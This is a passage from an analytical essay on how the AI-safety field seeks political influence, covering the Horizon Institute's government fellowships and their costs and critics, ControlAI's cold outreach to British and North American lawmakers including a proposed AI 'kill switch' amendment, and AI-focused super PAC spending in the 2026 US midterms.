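Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan were already established experts when they entered the White House. Since 2021 the field has also paid to train newcomers and find them jobs in government offices and think tanks. The main organisation doing this is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that received about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, according to tax filings. By early 2026 more than 80 people had started its placements, and most of those who finished have stayed in policy. Nobody has shown how many of them would have worked in policy anyway, or which policies would be different without them.

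### How Horizon places a fellow

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had earlier helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny directed. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting many people who understood AI well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He knew of few programmes that could give them that experience, so he started one.

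Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, which describes the process.

1. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience.
2. From January to March, the successful ones train part-time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.
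3. In April and May they look for a host, which can be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Horizon introduces them to possible hosts, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer.
4. From about the summer they work full-time for the host, which directs their work, while Horizon pays them. An ordinary fellow gets $130,000 a year plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Junior fellows get a base salary of $78,000, and senior fellows, a new category, get at least $190,000. A term lasts a year, or six months for junior fellows, and can be renewed.
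5. Afterwards, Horizon helps fellows find permanent jobs. They also belong to a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni, some of whom mentor people in another Horizon programme, the Career Accelerator, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

Placing a fellow in a government office is close to the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, since a busy office gets a specialist's time for free. But the host office sets the fellow's tasks, whereas a lobbyist decides which bill to help with. A fellow may still greatly influence how the office understands a problem, particularly if nobody else there knows the subject.

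Horizon has added other routes into policy. Its Career Accelerator offers up to $100,000 per participant, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. In 2026 Horizon also began recruiting experienced people to work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible, according to Opportunity Desk.

Its AI Policy Leadership Network is for senior policymakers who already have jobs. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes its dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, co-sponsors the network, which may help it reach Republicans.

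### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy paid for the first round before Horizon existed as a separate organisation. In January 2022 it put $2,869,940 into a cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme.

Only five of the 15 went into government. One joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, another joined a Senate subcommittee, and the others went to the Pentagon, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations. Three of them joined CSET or the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy already funded, so part of the money helped the field staff its own institutions.

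Horizon then found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. But more than half of the money listed came through organisations such as National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for individual donors. Their filings don't name those donors, so outsiders can't tell how much Horizon depends on a few people.

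The Horizon Institute for Public Service spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit and $5.2 million in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy and Grantable, so it probably still had most of the money it had raised by then. It has since used some of that money to grow. In 2026 it was training and placing another 35 fellows, its largest cohort yet, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advert from early that year.

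Horizon also claims to have moved more than 150 people into policy roles by the end of 2025. That is nearly twice its number of fellows at the time, so the total presumably includes people from its other programmes. Giving someone career advice is a smaller achievement than placing them for a year.

There is no public total for the whole field's spending. Open Philanthropy's grants to Georgetown and RAND helped train people for policy work but also paid for research.

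### Other fellowships

This kind of placement predates the field. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years. It placed more than 270 in 2023 (Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023), several times as many as Horizon placed in its first three or four years.

TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, grew out of Travis Moore's experience as a legislative aide. He had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill and found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions. He asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Congress once had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, according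 to Transformer.

Several smaller programmes are closer to the field. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins is part-time, and most of its fellows already work in biosecurity. It gives them training and contacts but doesn't place them in an office. The Talos fellowship in Europe trains people in AI policy and then helps them find paid placements of a few months, often in Brussels think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, runs a mentored policy research fellowship that lasts about three months.

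The costs of these programmes are hard to compare. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* mentions an $828,049 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but that money covered salaries and other running costs as well as developing researchers. Open Philanthropy also lists $141,222 for a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, but doesn't give the number of fellows.

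Horizon also funds other placement programmes. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it has given $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which places technical staff in the executive branch. We therefore can't reliably use TechCongress or AAAS to show what would happen without the field's money.

### Why the success rates are so high

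Horizon says that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy or government. These figures are good evidence that the programme is well run, but they don't measure influence.

Hosts have good reason to accept a skilled worker whom somebody else will pay. In its call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020. The year before, 100 congressional offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows. With that much demand, almost any competent applicant should find a host. Under the first cohort's rules, people became "fellows" only once they had a host, and those who didn't find one left the programme, so a placement rate that counted only fellows would have been 100% by definition.

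The retention rate depends heavily on who gets in. Zwetsloot said that Horizon has to pick people who are willing to live on a public salary long term, and such people would be more likely than most to stay in policy even without a fellowship.

Retention figures also depend on what counts as staying. An earlier call from the Horizon Institute for Public Service claimed 100% retention, but its examples included a graduate school. TechCongress uses a much narrower measure, which is staying in Congress. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay there and just under a third were able to. A TechCongress fellow who moved to a think tank would count as a success on Horizon's measure, so these figures don't show that TechCongress is less successful than Horizon.

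The closest thing to an outside evaluation is Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows and other people in Washington. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. People who have just received a year's salary from an organisation are also likely to speak well of it. No public study seems to compare Horizon's fellows with similar people who didn't get a place.

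Even a fellow who stays for decades may do little about existential risk. One early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, and others have worked on checking AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. This work is worthwhile, and it supports Horizon's claim that hosts set the agenda, but a donor who cares only about extinction is getting less than the number of placements suggests.

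### The price of one additional person

A donor should care about the number of people who enter policy because of the fellowship, which is smaller than the number who take part in it. The cost per additional person is the cost per fellow divided by the difference between the share of fellows who stay in policy and the share who would have entered policy anyway.

Suppose Horizon takes ten fellows on its 2026 terms, a $113,000 stipend and $15,000 for health care. That is $128,000 each for a year, or $1.28 million in total. Assume that nine of the ten stay in policy. We could estimate how many would have entered policy without the fellowship by looking at finalists whom Horizon rejected. If 60% of those finalists entered policy anyway, we would expect six of the ten fellows to have done so too, and the fellowship would have added three people at about $427,000 each. If 80% did, it would have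 added only one person, for $1.28 million.

All three rates are assumptions. The 90% is close to Horizon's claim, but the 60% and 80% are only illustrative. A fairly small change in the unknown rate triples the price, so a donor who doesn't know that rate can learn very little from retention among fellows.

The real cost is probably higher, because the example leaves out recruitment, training and Horizon's own staff. At the 2022 cohort's full cost of $191,000 per fellow, the two answers would be about $638,000 and $1.9 million. Fellows who renew for a second year cost even more. But the fellowship may get someone into policy years earlier than they would have managed alone, or into a much better post, and the example leaves out both benefits.

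Rejected finalists are an imperfect comparison too. Horizon presumably picks the stronger candidates, who would have done better anyway, so the comparison makes the fellowship look more effective than it is. Comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed would be fairer, as would drawing lots between candidates the selectors can't separate. Some of those who missed might still enter policy through TechCongress or another scheme, which would make Horizon look less effective than it is.

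Neither price is unreasonable by Washington standards. The Bankman-Fried brothers' group spent over $10 million on a single primary, which its candidate lost. That money would have paid for about 23 additional people at the lower price, or seven or eight at the higher one. Whether that would have been a better use of the money depends on what those people would have gone on to do.

### The Politico investigation

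Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Politico published Bordelon's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The fellows' congressional offices were well placed to influence AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him with it. According to a summary in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

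Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative threats to human survival and away from harms AI was already causing. They also alleged a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later made the same charge in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He objected to the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws that govern the industry.

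Horizon replied that the fellowship had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk, according to a transcript from the online news programme TYT (2023). Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He also said that former employees of AI companies are sometimes very critical of those companies.

Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to the funder. He said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

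The funder's call for the first cohort is slightly at odds with these replies. Open Philanthropy wanted people with an interest in, or knowledge of, the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and it asked applicants for a statement of motivation. Renewing a fellowship would also require its agreement. An interest in long-term impacts is not the same as a belief that AI will kill everyone, and Zwetsloot may well have made all the decisions. But a donor doesn't need to give instructions to people it recruited for having the right interests. The 2027 call is broader and asks mainly for expertise, so recent fellows may have been chosen less for their interests.

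Horizon's fellows seem to disagree with one another. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The charge of financial self-interest seems weaker than the charge about priorities. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so he stood to lose from some rules and perhaps to gain from others. A licensing requirement for advanced AI, for example, would burden Anthropic but might keep out smaller competitors. Nobody has produced evidence that a fellow influenced a bill to help the company. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was open about its interest in long-term risk and said it expected US policy to affect how these technologies turned out.

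### Who has to say who is paying

Two months after the first story, Bordelon described a rival scheme partly funded by AI companies. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had dinner with the head of AAAS in July 2023 and suggested sending AI experts to Congress quickly. He then wrote to friends asking for money, explaining that "many of my friends run these companies". By October, six fellows were working in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the funding, and Horizon had contributed its $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each got one of the six.

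AAAS said that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Horizon says much the same about its donors. But the companies had a more direct stake than Horizon's donors, since Congress was considering rules for the companies' products. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for the staff of the Banking Committee.

Some of the host offices defended the AAAS fellows. A spokesperson for Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said Wyden set the direction of the office's work on technology. The aide also called congressional offices "woefully underfunded" and said more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows. Heinrich's and Rounds's offices didn't respond. None of these replies was about Horizon's fellows, but its hosts would probably say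 something similar, since few senators would admit that a fellow was steering them.

The disclosure rules don't seem to treat Horizon fellows and company-funded fellows differently. Lazzaro and the Examiner both say that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows in Congress, but that act is mainly about federal agencies, and each chamber has its own rules. Senate Rule 41 requires a fellow's supervisor to tell the ethics committee who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor could name only Horizon for a Horizon fellow, or only AAAS for a company-funded one, without revealing the donors behind either nonprofit.

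A company that pays for a congressional aide's flight may leave a clearer public record than one that helps pay a fellow's salary for a year. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used House and Senate travel disclosures to show that a group full of AI industry lobbyists had taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

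Horizon and its first funder have voluntarily published a good deal. Open Philanthropy's grant page names all 15 of the first fellows and their hosts, and Bordelon found others on Horizon's website, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. The main gap is information about the individual donors who give through National Philanthropic Trust and similar organisations. A rule requiring fellowships to name their large donors would close that gap for both Horizon and AAAS.

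### Fellows and the bills around them

The best-known case since then concerns Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling their best chips to foreign ones. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final act that December. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the GAIN AI Act.

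The fellow could easily have worked on the bill, since fellows are there to help with such work. But many Republicans who worry about China want to restrict chip sales, so the office may have looked for a fellow because it already planned to work on the issue. Two other fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both got offers to stay in government, but somebody in those offices would have been doing that work anyway.

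In May 2024, Schumer's group, which also included Heinrich, Rounds and Young, published a plan for AI policy. It mentioned long-term risks, but its largest concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development. This suggests that fellows do not control their hosts, since three fellows in three important offices had not led these senators to campaign on extinction risk. The fellows may have influenced passages of the plan and may have helped the senators' staff ask AI companies better questions, but outsiders would not be able to see either effect.

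Fellowships can also be a poor way to build lasting knowledge. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that most technology fellows leave Congress within a year or two, so offices have to keep starting again. A fellow who moves to an agency or a think tank remains a useful contact for the field, but the office loses an expert. Zwetsloot has also said that fellowships can't replace permanent government staff in the long term.

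A fairly cheap way to find out more would be to compare the bills, hearings and letters of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one and missed out, starting a few years before the fellows arrived. When 100 offices want 30 fellows, about 70 go without, and Horizon could supply their names, since most of its fellows turn down at least one offer. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows choose their hosts, but every office in it would have shown the same interest in hosting one beforehand.

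## Can campaigners without contacts do as well as insiders?

In December 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began writing to British politicians. It had no fellows in Parliament and, by its own account, no contacts there. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on the dangers of superintelligence. The campaign is the best available test of whether the field needs relationships with politicians, although most of the evidence comes from ControlAI and its allies.

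### A 45-minute briefing

Cold outreach means contacting a politician without an introduction or an earlier tie. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) describes how one of ControlAI's policy advisers did it. The adviser first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so the adviser began writing to others too. When politicians didn't answer, the adviser kept writing. Nobody got angry, and some said thank you. Parliamentarians get so much mail that a reply often depends on which message is at the top of the inbox.

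Those who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two staff members, who asked them to sign the statement. The adviser also tried to remember to ask whether a colleague might be interested, and asked for an introduction if that colleague was hard to reach.

The adviser estimates that 80% to 85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

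This fits Haas's account of uncertain politicians better than Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model, because the staff were approaching people who hadn't yet taken a side. But Haas's theory requires advisers to be recognised experts, and ControlAI's weren't, so they had to get their authority from somewhere else.

### Counting the signatures

By mid-May 2025, the adviser had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, one in three of whom had signed. Just over a third of those briefed were MPs, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time, so leticiagarcia sensibly judges the meetings by what the politicians did afterwards, such as signing or offering to host an event.

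In a 2026 comparison of British campaigns, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with about three advisers working on the British legislatures. They also report that 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI met who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

But 48.5% of 160 is only about 78, so around 47 of the 125 signatures must have come another way. The conversion rate leaves out politicians who signed by email without a meeting, or who signed in person before the meeting started. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to these emails. The other 40 or so politicians may have been easy to recruit because they already agreed, or because a colleague had signed. The numbers are rough, since one meeting can include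 several politicians and some politicians may have had more than one meeting.

The share of politicians who signed rose from one in three to almost one in two. If both figures count the same thing, about 60% of the politicians who had meetings after May 2025 must have signed. The advisers may have become more persuasive, and they could show each new politician a longer list of colleagues who had signed. AI was also in the news more. Some politicians who hadn't signed by the first count may have signed later.

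Neither rate accounts for the politicians who ignored ControlAI's emails. Those who give a stranger 45 minutes to talk about AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, so the rate would likely be much lower if ControlAI briefed every member of Parliament. The experiments on briefings in American legislatures found much smaller effects, but they had a control group and ControlAI did not. ControlAI could easily create one by drawing lots to decide which politicians to invite this year and which next year.

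### What the politicians signed

The four-sentence statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. It praises specialised AI for helping growth, innovation and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It urges Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

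A politician could sign this without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the first sentence only reports what other people have said. For a Labour MP, signing the last sentence meant asking the government to keep a promise from its own manifesto. lgonza and the co-author class the request to sign as "high", and most politicians had taken no public position on superintelligence. But signing commits nobody to a vote. The parliamentary group for future generations had also found it much easier to sign up members than to get them to do anything.

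### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI provided much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The two openly declare this as a conflict of interest and ask readers to criticise their work.

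| Campaign | Who signed up | Time | Staff working on legislators | What they signed or joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | A statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Support for a referendum on the EU |
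| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, more than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | Up to 2, informally | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | An online pledge |
| Greenpeace | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | A voter's pledge on climate |
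| Results UK | More than 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | All-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | A motion for a climate law |

According to the comparison, ControlAI was "at or near the top" for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to. Only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sat at Westminster, and about half of those were peers, so it recruited roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, or just under three a month. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate over a much longer period. The People's Pledge recruited about seven a month, and Friends of the Earth about ten.

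The claim about resources is also doubtful. ControlAI's three advisers worked for 16 months, or four years of work in total, and gained about 31 signatories per adviser per year. Zero Hour's figure is 22 if it had two people and 45 if it had one. However, Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters putting pressure on politicians, and its issue was much more familiar. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started. ControlAI did well to match Zero Hour's rate on a subject that few politicians had thought about.

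(One of the percentages appears to be wrong. lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. But 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, and 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. The share at Westminster is between 6% and 7%.)

The People's Pledge had the best contacts of the nine campaigns, and it recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, a former member of Labour's national executive directed it, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. But a YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum before the campaign began, so contacts may explain only part of its success. The nine campaigns differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of contacts from that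 of public support.

lgonza and the co-author also chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns, so their sample overstates how well campaigns do and doesn't show how often they fail, with or without contacts. For every campaign as successful as ControlAI's, there may have been several by small groups whose emails nobody answered.

Friends of the Earth's climate campaign is the best evidence that outsiders can get a law passed. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and decades of experience, and David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, also wanted a bill. The campaign also had far more public support than ControlAI has in Britain.

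### Borrowed authority

lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI started with "no insider help whatsoever". This may be true of its contacts in Parliament, but the campaign depended heavily on work that well-connected people had already done.

leticiagarcia contrasts two ways to open a briefing. If the adviser simply said that AI could cause human extinction, the politician would ask how, and the adviser lacked the authority to give a convincing answer. It worked better to start with the 2023 statement on extinction and hand over the list of signatories. Politicians would read down the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates had signed. Then the adviser could explain why such people were worried.

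The adviser also cited the *International AI Safety Report* and a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". People in the field's network had helped produce much of this material. ControlAI's staff didn't need to know Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, but they relied on someone having persuaded both men to sign a public warning.

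Public opinion was another source of authority. ControlAI commissioned a YouGov survey in which 79% of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. An MP who doubts that extinction is likely may still notice figures like these. The adviser found newspaper articles useful too, and politicians often asked to keep them.

ControlAI also gained contacts as the campaign went on. Each signatory could introduce it to colleagues, and a longer list made the next politician less nervous about signing, as Centola and Macy's theory predicts, because people prefer not to be the first to do something that could make them look foolish. A peer who opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI began by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary transcripts.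 By then ControlAI had allies in Parliament, like any other lobby group. The campaign is therefore good evidence that people can build a network from nothing in about a year, but not that they can succeed without one.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), reported in March that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, and that its work had led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. One staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The witnesses included Miotti and a colleague, as well as Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, and David Krueger, who had worked for Britain's taskforce. Cold outreach apparently got Parliament's attention, but many of the experts came from the field's existing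 network.

In Washington, one or two ControlAI staff had met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices, about one in six, by May 2026. ControlAI also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, though the number of people who wrote was probably much smaller. An earlier count for Britain and America together was 160,000 messages from 30,000 people, an average of more than five each.

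In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). ControlAI had been asking Congress for such a ban. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a new government department, and ControlAI doesn't claim credit for the bill in its account of its American work. The two politicians could have got the idea from many sources, including the previous year's statement by the Future of Life Institute.

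### Who meets the ministers

In Britain, ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, the parliamentarians who hold no government post, while AI companies met ministers. In official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, which leads on AI, the industry had 314 meetings, about five a week, and ControlAI had none.

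Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings with that department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. lgonza and the co-author put the overall ratio there at 8.7 industry voices to one. (This doesn't quite fit their other figures, since 28 voices at that ratio would imply about 244 industry meetings, so they presumably counted some meetings differently.)

They warn that the comparison is not like for like, because the companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI's campaign was aimed at Parliament. The government's records don't include ControlAI's 160 briefings or company lobbyists' meetings with MPs or special advisers. They also point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Many of the 530 meetings were probably about data centres, jobs or software for public services rather than blocking safety rules.

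Even so, the difference matters because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually defeat any bill or amendment it dislikes. The responsible minister's agreement is therefore worth more than 125 signatures from all parties. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, but it seems to have found backbenchers much easier to reach by cold outreach than the people who could change the policy.

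### The amendment

In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed adding new clause 12 to the government's cyber security bill. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the clause. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the clause's backers included two MPs who rarely agree, the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell.

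The clause would have let the government take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The emergency had to involve a compromised computer network, be caused at least partly by AI, and carry a reasonable likelihood of disaster. A minister who used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the data centre's operator could have appealed to the High Court. Operators would have had to hold regular drills, and the government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

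This is much more specific than the statement. It also relies less on fear of extinction, since a minister worried only about hackers could want the same power. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling the House of Commons on June 2 that most people would be surprised to learn there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. The timing was also good, because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had found thousands of security flaws.

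The government didn't endorse the clause, despite the signatures. MPs debated it alongside many others on June 16, but Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists votes on only three proposals, all of which the government defeated, and new clause 12 wasn't one. Backbenchers often propose amendments to get a subject discussed, without expecting to win. The bill then passed its final stage in the Commons without the clause, though the House of Lords could still add something similar.

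Sobel tried again on September 8, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links it to the American proposals and to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

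That is a better list than most lobby groups could assemble, and its signatories endorsed an actual ban. The government rejected the bill anyway, and bills of this kind almost never become law without government support. In under two years, ControlAI had won support from some parliamentarians but had not got a ban passed into law.

Insiders in Britain have done better than campaigners without contacts, though not by as much as their access might suggest. They helped to get the Lords inquiry on risk planning, but they didn't get a chief risk officer or the binding AI rules that Labour had promised. Both groups have stalled on policies that would take power from ministers or impose costs on large companies.

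### Money and the 2026 elections

Voters and donors can influence a politician whom no adviser can reach. In the 2026 American midterms, several groups tried this through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, of which the tech right spent $27.9 million and the AI safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million.

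The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the tech right's main network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network still lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina it spent at least $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate, but her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

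Public First, the safety network that Brad Carson speaks for, backed candidates from both parties. All the Democrats Gage lists won, including Scott Wiener in California, but four of the five Republicans lost. Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit behind the network.

The populist groups spent money against candidates instead of for them, and Gage credits them with 11 successes out of 11. (One senator, Jon Husted of Ohio, is on both groups' lists, so ten politicians lost.) *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported in October, before election day, that one of the groups' allies, Guardrails Action, had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules.

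These results are poor evidence that the money changed votes. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so groups that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans would have done well whatever they spent. Public First's record is what such a wave would produce, and nine of the ten politicians the populists targeted were Republicans.

If each of the nine Republicans the populists targeted already had a 90% chance of losing, all nine would lose about 39% of the time even if the advertisements had no effect, and more often if the same national swing decided every race. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat, so a national swing against Republicans doesn't explain his defeat. But this was only one race, and he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing similar districts where the groups did and didn't spend money would be more informative than counting winners.

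The Bankman-Fried brothers had already shown that a donor can spend heavily and lose. A win is just as hard to interpret. If a safety group spends $2 million supporting a candidate who wins, the money may have decided the race, or the group may have picked someone who was going to win anyway.

However, election spending can influence politicians even if it sways no voters. A senator who believes that AI money helped to defeat Husted may avoid that money or vote for stricter rules, whether or not the belief is correct. The populists say openly that they want to make the industry's donations toxic. This tactic works through fear, so the senator doesn't need to trust anyone in the field or accept their estimate of the risk.

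Voters' concerns about AI also differ from the field's. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the clearest results came from 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. Somebody can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without worrying about extinction. ControlAI itself doesn't support a moratorium on data centres, because it thinks one wouldn't prevent superintelligence. A politician who does what these voters want may do little about the risk that ControlAI cares about.

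Money hasn't removed the need for relationships either. Public First relies on Carson, a former congressman, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead one of the populist groups. A new member of Congress can learn from advertisements that AI is important, but not how to write a licensing rule or which experts to consult. The winners take their seats in January 2027, and the bills they sponsor and their votes will be better evidence of what the $72.3 million bought.

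## Do close networks narrow the risks that politicians hear about?

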